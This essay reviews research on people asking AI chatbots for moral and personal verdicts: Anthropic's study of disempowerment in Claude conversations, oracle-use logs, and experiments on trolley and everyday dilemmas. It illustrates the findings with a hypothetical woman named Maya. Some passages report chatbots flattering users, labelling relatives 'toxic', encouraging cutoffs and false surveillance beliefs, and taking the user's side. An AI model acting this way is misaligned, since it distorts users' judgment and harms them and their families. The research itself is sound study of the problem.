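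The researchers would have to rule out other reasons for people's objections. Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum found that people on the political left tended to approve of nudges when the examples served liberal aims and oppose them when they served conservative ones, while people on the right did the reverse. Maya might likewise forgive hidden steering that led where she already wanted to go. Each group should therefore include equal numbers of people leaning towards and against the advisor's verdict. People also dislike asking for something and not getting it, whatever the reason, so another group could be told that a technical fault prevented the advisor from giving verdicts. If they were just as annoyed as those whose advisor withheld its verdict for their own good, the annoyance would be ordinary disappointment rather than a reaction to paternalism.

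The prediction is wrong if people object to verdicts they requested as much as to the other two, or if agreeing to the questions beforehand makes no difference. It is about what users resent, which is only a partial guide to what wrongs them. People will not complain about being steered by an advisor if they never discover it, and they may be happy with verdicts that, if Mill is right, are weakening their judgment.

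## How often users hand their judgments to an AI system

Mill, Dworkin and the others make different predictions about people who let an advisor judge for them, and the predictions matter more if many people do so. Surveys are a poor guide to how common this is because few people remember how they worded a question to a chatbot months ago, but chat logs preserve the wording.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives, with questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?" Anthropic says it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Two other studies from 2026 tried to get closer to an answer. One searched conversations for signs that users' beliefs, values or actions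 were no longer their own. The other compared what people ask of chatbots with what they think they ask.

### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values.

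Each of these could happen to Maya separately. A chatbot might falsely convince her that her father will hardly notice she has gone. She might see his situation accurately but start to rank her career above him because the chatbot's advice does, although her career isn't what she cares about most. Or she might know the facts and what she values, ask the chatbot to write to her father, and send a letter much colder than she feels.

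This definition is closer to Gerald Dworkin's concerns than to Mill's. Sharma and colleagues say that neither deferring nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars is no worse off if they have GPS. They look at whether people's judgments and actions fit their values on a given occasion, not whether people have kept the capacity to judge. If Maya's judgment had weakened through a year of disuse but the chatbot's verdicts still happened to match her values, she would not count as disempowered.

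A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compared this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. Doctors control prescriptions and explain illnesses, so they could harm their patients, but most use that power in the patient's interest. The researchers called the harm "actualized" only if the conversation contained some sign of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting having followed the advice.

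For value judgments, they rated the potential on a four-step scale. It is "none" if the chatbot helps users clarify their own values, and "mild" if users occasionally ask for its opinion but keep the final say. It is "moderate" if they regularly ask it to judge right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person. It is "severe" if they systematically hand over moral judgment and say things like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

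Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely:

- authority projection, or treating the chatbot as a superior whose judgment settles matters
- emotional attachment to it
- reliance and dependency, or needing it to get through ordinary life
- vulnerability, such as a bereavement, a breakup or a mental health crisis

As each of these factors became more severe, the potential for disempowerment generally rose, and so did the share of risky conversations with signs of actual harm. The third factor resembles what happens to Maya after her year of questions. In one group of severe cases, users asked what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed. People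 may therefore rely heavily on an AI partly because they have nobody else to ask.

### How the classifiers worked, and what they found

To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the 1.5 million conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these for the three kinds of distortion and the four amplifying factors. If it rated the potential for distortion as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs of actual harm. It then summarised what the user and the chatbot had done, and software grouped similar summaries into clusters that the researchers could read.

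These are the approximate rates, some of which come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Distortion of | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none detected |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

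About one conversation in 190 involved moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments. That is rare, but people mostly use Claude for work. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate of moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for software development. (A chart in Anthropic's summary puts the relationships figure at about 9.5%.) A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and the same overall rates would have about 48,000 a day with severe potential for distorted value judgments.

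The ratings behind these numbers are rough. Sharma and colleagues checked them against one person's ratings of 50 conversations that users had shared with Anthropic as feedback. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. Coming within one step is not very hard on a four-step scale, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would do so for every rating except "severe".

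Estimates for rare categories are especially sensitive to rating mistakes. If Opus wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 4,000 as severe for value judgments, about half of the severe cases would be false alarms, and a check on 50 conversations could not reveal an error rate that low. The first filter also makes the opposite mistake. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe on one of the three distortions.

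In one cluster of conversations, users asked questions about their families, such as "am I selfish" and "do I owe her". The chatbot called relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic", told users they had done the right thing, and did little to help them work out their own views on family obligation. Some users said they trusted its moral judgment above their own, and some cut off contact with relatives based on its judgments. Across the value judgment clusters, nearly all users had asked for the verdicts, and few argued with them.

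These descriptions probably exaggerate. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a guide to interpreting output from the same tool, warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". The instructions to the model that writes them slightly favour clear descriptions of harm, and a cluster's label can be more alarming than its typical conversation. Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use clusters to estimate how common a harm is. Sharma and colleagues avoided one of the problems the appendix describes by clustering only conversations that a separate classifier had already rated. But they also used the cluster descriptions to estimate how often users pushed back or the chatbot judged somebody's character, and those estimates deserve less trust than the rates in the table.

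### Regret over messages but not over judgments

The clearest signs of harm came from users who sent a partner, parent or former partner a message that Claude had written or coached them to write, and then came back upset. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", though these quotations are illustrative because the tool does not reproduce users' exact words. Users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, such as that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, mostly kept believing them and expressed no regret.

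Among the 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. This might mean that such distortion is rare, but their method could easily have missed it.

The researchers could detect such a distortion only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone who sends a message to a former partner often gets a reply within the hour and may return to complain about it. Maya gets no such quick feedback when she accepts that grown children owe their parents nothing. If she has adopted that view, she will also use it to judge the chatbot's advice, so the advice will seem sound. She might change her mind five years later, but she would be unlikely to reopen the old conversation to say so. The researchers similarly compare such users to people who lose themselves in a relationship and notice only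 years later.

To develop the classifiers for actual harm, Sharma and colleagues adjusted their instructions until the results matched their own judgment on a handful of real examples. They had examples for beliefs and actions but could not find any for value judgments, so they never confirmed that the classifier for value judgments would recognise a real case.

Looking at one conversation at a time also hides slow changes. Suppose Maya asks 300 small questions in a year, each in a new conversation, and follows every answer. Only someone who saw all 300 conversations could tell that she had given up judging for herself. Each one alone might count as mild, because she asks for one opinion and says nothing that suggests a wider habit.

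### Ratings and the rise over time

Anthropic deletes most conversations after a while, but it waits longer to delete those that users have rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these rated conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgments had actually become distorted, but were still high when users had adopted false beliefs. These ratings come from different conversations, so they don't show that the same people liked handing over their judgment until they saw the results. The researchers also used expressions of regret to identify actual harm, so those conversations were likely to get low ratings anyway.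 The low ratings for distorted value judgments depend on a classifier that had flagged no such cases in the main sample and that nobody had been able to test on a real example.

The high ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies took over the user's judgment about as often as replies picked at random. This model's scores therefore neither encouraged the behaviour, as the thumbs-up ratings might have done, nor discouraged it.

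The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. People were bringing more personal matters to Claude, but that cannot fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest subjects. Anthropic had released new models in May, but the increase was too gradual for those releases to explain all of it. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Much of the change may also have been in who gave ratings and why. As models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have complained about them, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

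Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on AI companies' reports about how people use their products: "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Anthropic has since let three outside groups design their own analyses of roughly 250,000 conversations each, although the conversations stayed on its servers. The second study avoids this problem because its data came from public collections and from users themselves.

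### Asking a chatbot as one might ask an oracle

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how often people treat large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, as all-knowing authorities on personal questions that have no agreed answer. They sorted such questions into four tasks. For each task, a user can ask the model to judge the question itself, which gives it an "oracle" role, or to help them judge it, which does not. Here are the four pairs of roles, with questions Maya might ask.

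| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is Dad angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "What might explain why Dad has gone quiet?" |
| Judging what is right or appropriate | Evaluator: "Would it be selfish to go?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see a daughter leaving now?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I go?" | Strategist: "What could I do besides accept or refuse?" |
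| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Tell my brother I'm going." | Editor: "Make my message to my brother kinder." |

Only the evaluator and the decision-maker give verdicts, and many of their verdicts have little to do with morality. Asking for an evening plan, for example, counts as treating the model as a decision-maker. Cheng and colleagues were otherwise cautious. They did not count it as a request for judgment when a user only described a situation or a feeling, even if the user was hoping for a judgment.

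A language model assigned a role to each message. Two people independently labelled 219 of the messages, and the model's labels matched theirs about as well as their labels matched each other. Agreement was good but far from perfect. The main role can be hard to identify in a message that asks for several things.

Cheng and colleagues first looked at two public collections. From WildChat, which contains conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, they took about 60,000 messages with some personal element. ThoughtTrace contains about 8,500 messages that 1,058 people sent to various models in 2026. Most of the messages in both fitted none of the eight roles. Among those that did, when people wanted to understand somebody or judge whether something was right, they used the model as an oracle more than 90% of the time, asking for an answer instead of a range of views. When people were choosing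 what to do, only about 45% asked the model to choose for them.

So people may be more careful with decisions than with the judgments behind them. Maya might never ask "Should I go?" but still ask whether it would be selfish, whether her brother is being unfair and whether her father is angry. If she accepted all three answers, she would have little left to decide.

Public collections of chatbot conversations may not reflect what people ask in private. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a tool that let people upload their own ChatGPT or Claude histories, see an analysis of them and share the resulting labels without sharing the conversations. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified, mainly because they regularly asked a chatbot about personal matters, and 52 finished. They contributed 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

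Among the messages that fitted one of the eight roles, the share that treated the model as an oracle rose steadily over those years. Oracle messages also rose from 7.3% of all messages in the first three months to 13.0% in the last, but the overall trend on that measure could have been due to chance. The early figures are also very unreliable, because the first period has only 82 messages from 3 people, while the last has 23,714 from all 52.

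Trends within particular subjects are more informative about moral advice. Between September 2024 and August 2026, participants increasingly asked the model for evaluations about both work and relationships. They also asked it to make more of their decisions at work, but not in their relationships, and to write fewer messages for them. They seem to have increasingly wanted the model's assessment of their conduct while still deciding for themselves what to do about the people close to them. This pattern doesn't fit well with a general increase in delegation.

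### What people think they ask for

Before uploading anything, the 52 participants ranked the ways they used AI by frequency. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. Having the AI decide what they should do ranked fourth in the group's estimates but first in their logs. Getting more information to make a judgment ranked second in their estimates but second from last in the logs.

The wording may explain part of this gap. People who look up facts before making up their minds could truthfully say that AI helps them "get more information to make a judgment". But the model that labelled their messages would not have assigned a purely factual question to any of the eight roles. These people would appear to have overestimated their careful use of AI when they had only understood the wording differently. The wording could not explain why so many underestimated how often they asked for decisions,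 since "decide what I should do" is hard to misread.

The participants then saw charts of their own use, with examples from their own messages. Nearly all accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One had not expected to be asking the AI what to think or do in 66% of the relevant messages. Another wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

Of the 52 respondents, 23 said they used AI more than they wished, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 4 said they used it less than they wished. This question was about AI use in general, so some of the 23 may have been thinking about screen time or their jobs. Their answers about what they would like to change are more revealing. Nineteen wanted to rely less on AI as an oracle, and most of these wanted to change how they made decisions, for instance by trusting their instincts more. Another 7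 wanted to use AI more, and 6 planned no change.

The wording of the charts may have encouraged some of this. Cheng and colleagues tried not to suggest that any kind of use was bad, and asked participants only about the benefits. But the charts labeled oracle use "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself". Few people would be proud to learn that they mostly did the first. The researchers did not follow up to see whether participants changed anything, and had no comparison group that saw the same numbers under more neutral labels.

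### An experiment with a supposed human

People might ask a friend for just as many verdicts. To find out whether they treat AI differently, Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 520 Americans. Each participant chose a real decision they were unsure about, such as whether to take a job offer or contact a friend they had lost touch with, and discussed it with a partner over six to eight turns. The researchers truthfully told about half of the participants that the partner was an AI. They told the rest that it was another participant, though about a quarter of them later said they had found that hard to believe.

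Participants who knew they were talking to an AI used it as an oracle, asking for its judgment, in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those told their partner was a person. The difference remained when the researchers excluded participants who doubted what they had heard about their partner. Most of it came from requests for the partner to make the decision. At least one oracle request came from 65% of the AI group and 51% of the other group, so asking for a judgment is also common when people are told their advisor is a person.

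The supposed human, however, was also a language model, which the researchers had told to play a participant. The two groups therefore differed in the kinds of replies they received as well as in what they were told about who was replying. Their first messages, written before they received any reply, are the best guide to what they expected from their partner. About 30% of first messages to the AI treated it as an oracle, compared with 26% of those to the supposed human, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The groups differed clearly only once the conversation was under way.

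That suggests that people ask an AI for more verdicts partly because of how it replies, not just because of what they believe about it. People may be more likely to ask a model to decide when it sounds like an assistant than when it chats like a stranger with problems of its own. Consistent with this, participants in a three-week trial made more oracle requests to models that took sides than to a balanced one. Beliefs may also matter. Within the AI group, people who had described AI more warmly beforehand were more likely to make an oracle request, but the researchers did not assign those attitudes, so they may not be the cause.

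### Asking for a verdict is not deferring to it

The same experiment shows that counting requests does not measure how much people defer. People who talked to the AI asked for far more verdicts than people who talked to the supposed human, but the two groups changed their minds about their decisions by almost exactly the same amount. People who asked for at least one verdict changed their minds more than those who asked for none, but they may have followed the answers or asked because they were less settled to begin with.

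People can have good reasons to ask for a verdict they don't intend to follow. Cheng and colleagues cite research finding that when people toss a coin to make a decision, their feelings about the result tend to reflect what they already preferred. Maya could use a chatbot in the same way. If she asks "Should I go?" and the chatbot says no, she learns from her disappointment how much she wants the job. The classifier would label her message as a request for a decision, even though she didn't defer to the answer.

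People can also defer without asking for a verdict. If Maya asks for a balanced list of considerations and does whatever the first one favours, her message counts as non-oracle use even though she deferred. Counting requests can therefore make deference look more or less common than it is.

Sharma and colleagues come somewhat closer to measuring deference, because they rated whole conversations, including whether the user seemed to accept what the chatbot said. Cheng and colleagues count a single "Should I go?" as an oracle request. Sharma and colleagues would probably rate it as mild, and as moderate only if Maya regularly let the chatbot settle what was right. This helps explain why Cheng and colleagues found oracle requests in 13% of recent messages, while Sharma and colleagues found serious potential for distorted value judgments in about 0.5% of conversations. The 52 donors were also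 unusually keen on asking AI about their lives, and many of their requests were for emails and plans.

A user who writes "you're right" may be polite, or may have found the reasons convincing. We can tell whether the user deferred only if we know why they accepted the verdict, and a transcript rarely shows that. The evidence suggests that regular users often ask for verdicts but seldom hand over their moral judgment entirely in any one conversation. No one knows how many people gradually stop judging for themselves over hundreds of conversations.

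### Unawareness, regret and Dworkin's prediction

Gerald Dworkin's account implies that deference is harmless if people know about it, would endorse it on reflection and were not manipulated into it. Cheng and colleagues came close to checking the first two conditions when they showed 52 people records of their own AI use. The records showed what people had asked for but not what they did afterwards.

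Many of the 52 did not know how they used AI overall. They presumably knew each time that they were asking for a decision, but the total surprised them. The total is what matters because Dworkin applied autonomy to long stretches of a life. After seeing it, 19 wanted to rely less on AI as an oracle. If these people also followed the verdicts they asked for, their deference failed Dworkin's test, because they had not noticed the pattern and did not endorse it once they had. Those who saw their own totals and planned no change come much closer to passing.

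This is evidence that his conditions often go unmet, but the prediction is also that people come to harm when, and only when, they are unmet. Nobody compared the lives of participants who disowned their habit with those of participants who stood by it. Wanting to cut down isn't much evidence of harm by itself, since people also say they want to watch less television.

The regret that Sharma and colleagues found is closer to what the prediction requires. "It wasn't me" is almost exactly how one would expect people to describe an action that was not their own. But many of these users expressed regret after a message had led to a quarrel or a rejection, and people also regret messages they wrote themselves. To show that handing over their judgment caused the regret, one would need to compare these users with people whose own messages had been received equally badly.

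A lack of regret is even harder to interpret. Anthropic stresses that users in these conversations were "voluntarily ceding" their judgment and that Claude was not pushing them. On Dworkin's account, people can cede their judgment autonomously, but not if flattery or false confidence has damaged their ability to reflect. Most of the users who adopted false beliefs with the chatbot's encouragement expressed no regret, though they are among the least autonomous people in either study. Regret can therefore reveal a problem, but users may also be content when there is one.

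Two of the donors show what Dworkin's view adds to a count of requests. One, who wrote "I doubt myself a LOT", had only just discovered how often they asked AI what to think or do. The other already knew that they let AI make decisions when they were stressed, and said they went back to working things out themselves when life returned to normal. Their logs might contain the same number of requests for a verdict, but the second donor could already describe when they relied on AI and when they stopped.

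## What AI advice does to people's judgments, actions and well-being

A transcript can show that Maya asked for a verdict and thanked the chatbot for it, but not what she would have thought or done without it. Experiments can help answer that question because researchers choose who gets which advice and then compare the groups. To trace the effect of one reply on Maya, they would need to know whether it changed her view about the job, whether she acted on that view, and whether she and her father were better off afterwards. Most experiments cover only one or two of these steps. The evidence on judgment comes largely from invented dilemmas, while the evidence on action and well-being comes largely from people discussing their own problems.

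### How to separate deference from persuasion

If Maya changes her mind after reading a reply, its reasons may have persuaded her, or she may have deferred to its verdict. Her new opinion looks the same either way, so researchers have to design the advice in a way that lets them tell which happened.

One way to test whether people respond to an advisor's reasons or simply defer is to keep the verdict fixed and vary the reasons. If they respond to reasons, a good reason should move them further than the bare verdict does. Comparing good reasons with absurd ones isn't enough, because an absurd reason also makes the advisor look unreliable, and even people who usually defer may stop when they notice that.

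Researchers can also attribute the same advice to either a chatbot or a philosopher. Readers who defer to authority should follow it more when it comes from the source they respect more, and the attribution should not affect readers who weigh only the reasons. But if the attribution makes no difference, people might still be deferring to both sources equally. Presenting the same considerations as an unsigned list, with no advisor, would be more informative.

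The most demanding method is to give people a new case, because someone who adopted only the AI's verdict has no reasoning to apply to it.

### Advice about a runaway trolley

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, three researchers in Germany asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some replies and against it in others, although the researchers had changed only the wording of the question. They then showed these replies to people and asked whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge, killing the stranger, to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Of those who read advice in favour of the sacrifice, 63% thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it.

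*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports these results, first published in 2023, and a follow-up with 1,269 Americans. In the follow-up, half of the participants read a reply with the argument and half read only the verdict. The researchers also attributed some replies to an unnamed "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT. The table gives the share of each group who thought it right to push the stranger.

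| Advice | In favour of pushing | Against pushing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, verdict only | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Adding arguments did not make the advice more influential. The gaps are slightly narrower in the rows that include arguments, though chance could explain the difference. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice did find it more plausible when it came with an argument, rating it 4.31 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.49 when it did not. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find such dilemmas distressing, welcome any way out and then rationalise the judgment they have made.

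These gaps probably overstate how easily a chatbot can change people's moral views. The researchers chose the bridge case because earlier studies had found advice surprisingly influential in it. They also analysed only participants who could afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was, and people who ignore advice are presumably more likely to forget it. There was no group without advice, so the gap combines the effects of advice for and against pushing the stranger. Most people normally think pushing him is wrong, which suggests that the advice in favour accounts for most of the gap.

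In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff (2026) tested the effect of advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing people. Advice not to sacrifice anyone made participants more likely to refuse, but advice in favour had little effect. These results differ from those in the bridge case, perhaps because Wolff deliberately used dilemmas of varying difficulty. The bridge result is therefore not enough to conclude that a chatbot can talk most people into a sacrifice in other dilemmas.

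Wolff agrees with Krügel's group that people follow AI advice about as readily as human advice. In another of Wolff's experiments, participants saw advice from an AI and a person together. When the two disagreed, participants chose according to what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed, not who had given it. In a further experiment, participants decided before seeing any advice, and many reversed their decisions when the advice opposed them. Those who found the advice more helpful were more likely to reverse. They may have judged the advice on its merits, but they may also have called it helpful because they had just followed it.

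### Whether reasons make a difference in everyday dilemmas

Ethan Landes, who helped develop the contrast between authority machines and inspiration machines, has since tested how people respond to advice about problems more ordinary than whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

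Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, report three experiments with British participants. In the first, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice favouring either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants thought it came from a philosopher with a PhD. On a 100-point scale from selfish to generous, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. The supposed source of the advice made no detectable difference, even though participants considered the philosopher more reliable.

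The second experiment tested whether people defer to an advisor with a good record. The 490 participants first answered a dilemma and then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave half of them sensible replies and the other half useless ones. For example, when someone asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the sensible version at 38 and the useless version at −33. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice about the original dilemma, and they answered it again.

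The useless version of the advisor influenced people as much as the sensible one. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option in both groups, while generous advice moved them between 6 and 11 points the other way. Participants can't have been deferring to a reputation for good advice, because half of them had just watched the advisor fail. The shifts are probably larger than they would be for everyday dilemmas in general, because the researchers used the two dilemmas for which advice had been most persuasive in the first experiment.

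The third experiment tested whether the reasons in the final piece of advice were good enough to persuade people whatever they thought of AdviceAI. It kept the selfish verdict fixed and varied what followed it. Some of the 663 participants read the original reasons. Others read a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which kept the advice the same length. The rest read that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

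The bare verdict moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The original reasons moved them about 10 points, but chance could explain the difference. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points towards the generous option instead, a result the researchers had not predicted and advise treating with caution. They conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if nothing looks wrong, adopt the verdict. *Tailored to you*, a 2026 study of personalised models, cites the experiment as evidence that people do not adopt AI advice blindly. That is true, but it takes little moral judgment to recognise an absurd reason, such as the claim that squirrels can predict laptop prices.

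Mistakes about parents and careers are harder to notice. If a chatbot told Maya that her father would soon forget she had gone, the reason would sound plausible, and she might not see that it has little to do with what she owes him now. Landes and colleagues did not test weak but plausible reasons, which are the kind a chatbot is most likely to give.

### How strong the case for deference is

The prediction drawn from Hills and Howell was that verdicts change people's minds about equally whether the reasons are strong, weak or missing. It held in both the bridge and laptop cases when researchers compared strong reasons with none. It failed when the reasons were absurd, and it has not been tested with weak ones. Neither Krügel's group nor Landes's tested whether people could apply what they had read to a new case.

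A bare verdict may also work as well as a reasoned one because the dilemmas already contain the main reasons. Readers can see for themselves that five lives are more than one in the bridge dilemma and that $300 is more than $200 in the laptop dilemma. A verdict could prompt them to give more weight to a reason they had already seen, which would be closer to inspiration than to deference. To rule this out, researchers would need dilemmas in which only the advisor supplies the decisive consideration. The chatbot's remark that Maya's father may soon be unable to take part in the decision is that kind of reason, and it would probably move her more than a bare "talk to him first".

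The laptop experiment might also have missed a real advantage for good reasons. Its sample was large enough to detect a difference of roughly 8 points (about a quarter of a standard deviation) in people's final answers, but the whole effect of the advice was only about that size. Although comparing each person's answers before and after the advice is more sensitive, it could still miss a few points that a good reason adds to a verdict's effect.

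People do respond to evidence from chatbots on other subjects. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which short conversations with a language model reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. Those conversations were about facts, and participants could argue back, so they had much more reason to think than people reading four sentences of fixed text about somebody else's laptop.

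People's explanations of why they changed their minds don't reliably show whether the reasons or the verdict persuaded them. In the laptop experiment, people who read good reasons were more likely than people who read none to say the reasons had made them rethink, though both groups' answers moved by about the same amount. Most participants said they would have given the same answer anyway. Maya might therefore sincerely tell her aunt that the chatbot's reasons convinced her, even though she would have accepted its verdict without them.

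People do care about an advisor's reasons when they choose one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then showed them advice from three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who puts family first, one advisor recommended keeping the time because being present is how parents care. Another recommended keeping it because this would leave the person free for a bigger job later, which is the right decision for the wrong reason. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help the family.

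When asked which advisor they would consult, participants most often chose the one that matched their values but not the decision those values favoured, in 40% of cases. They preferred it by 8 percentage points to the advisor that matched both, and by 10 points to the one that matched only the decision. Some may have wanted a challenge from somebody who cared about the same things. Others may have agreed with its advice, because the researchers inferred the favoured decision from a values questionnaire, and people's values don't always predict what they want. For example, a parent who puts family first can still want a promotion.

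The preference weakened when participants considered giving the same advisors new tasks. Participants also refused all three advisors more often when the task was to act on their behalf (38% of cases) than when it was to give advice (12%). Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's judgment changed, so their results are compatible with those of Landes and colleagues. People may pick an advisor for the reasons it gives and then pay little attention to those reasons.

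### From advice to action

People might be more careful with their own problems than with a question about a stranger's laptop, because they have to live with the consequences. They also know much more about their own problems than about an invented one, so a few sentences from a chatbot should influence them less.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, work or relationship problem of their own with GPT-4o. The rest, the comparison group, talked to it about their hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to answer more questions.

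By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also offered suggestions to those who talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed those. With so many people reporting that they followed a passing tip about a hobby, "following advice" must include many things that are easy to do or that people had already planned. Because both groups received some advice, the gap of 16 percentage points doesn't measure how many actions the personal advice caused. Measuring that would require a third group who thought about their own problems for 20 minutes without a chatbot.

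People followed advice almost as readily when their problems were more serious. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they followed the advice, and people were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. But few participants brought anything as serious as Maya's decision, and the researchers did not assign problems at random, so we can infer little from this about how people treat life-changing advice.

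The researchers randomly gave some versions of the chatbot access to participants' personal details and questionnaire answers, which raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This fits Mill's complaint that outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, though people may also trust advice more because it mentions their circumstances, whether or not it suits them.

Religious believers in this trial were more likely than others to report following the advice. Zheng and colleagues had found that more religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often, but could not tell whether they acted on it. The trial only partly answers that question, because its advice was mostly about practical matters.

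Luettgau and colleagues' trial measures influence on action, but it cannot separate deference from persuasion because they did not vary the reasons given for the advice. Participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that they were not just hearing their own plans repeated. They could still have been persuaded by good reasons. If GPT-4o told somebody to ask their manager for a written job description and explained why, for example, they might do it because they saw the point.

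### Whether people were better off

Participants who had discussed a problem were no better off two to three weeks later than those who had talked about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, loneliness and similar matters into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to where each had started. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Talking about hobbies had temporarily cheered the other group up, so the early gap does not necessarily mean that the advice upset people.

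Because averages can hide people who did badly, the researchers counted how many participants moved into the range that doctors use to screen for depression or anxiety. Between 6% and 8% did in each group, with no sign that personal advice made this more likely. The researchers had also added a filter for harmful replies, which most chatbots at the time did not have in that form. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

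People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, but people who followed tips about their hobbies improved by at least as much. The difference is therefore less likely to come from the advice itself than from readiness to make changes, which leads people both to follow advice and to feel better. Giving the AI access to people's personal details raised their later well-being slightly, by 0.05, but even personalised advice did no better than talking about hobbies.

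Other studies have found more limited benefits. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, published in 2025, reports that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially about negative subjects. Journaling is a useful comparison because it also gave people a chance to reflect, but the study measured only how they felt at the time. In two studies with 210 participants, *When AI Gives Advice* had experts compare advice from language models with the most popular replies on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and for warmth and effectiveness. These rankings are evidence of the advice's quality, but they don't show how it affected anyone who took it.

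Measuring only the user's own well-being is also not enough to evaluate moral advice. Maya may be less happy for a year if she stays with her father and still have done the right thing. If she leaves and feels relieved, her well-being score goes up even if he is lonely. A trial that followed only Maya would miss the effects on her family. Researchers could also ask her father, brother and aunt how things had gone, but none of these studies did anything similar.

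### When the advisor takes the user's side

Other experiments have looked at how advice affects people's relationships, or at least their intentions towards the other person. Suppose Maya misses a Sunday call with her father and he is hurt. She asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong, and it tells her that she has been under a lot of pressure and that looking after herself was reasonable. She may well be less inclined to ring him and apologise afterwards.

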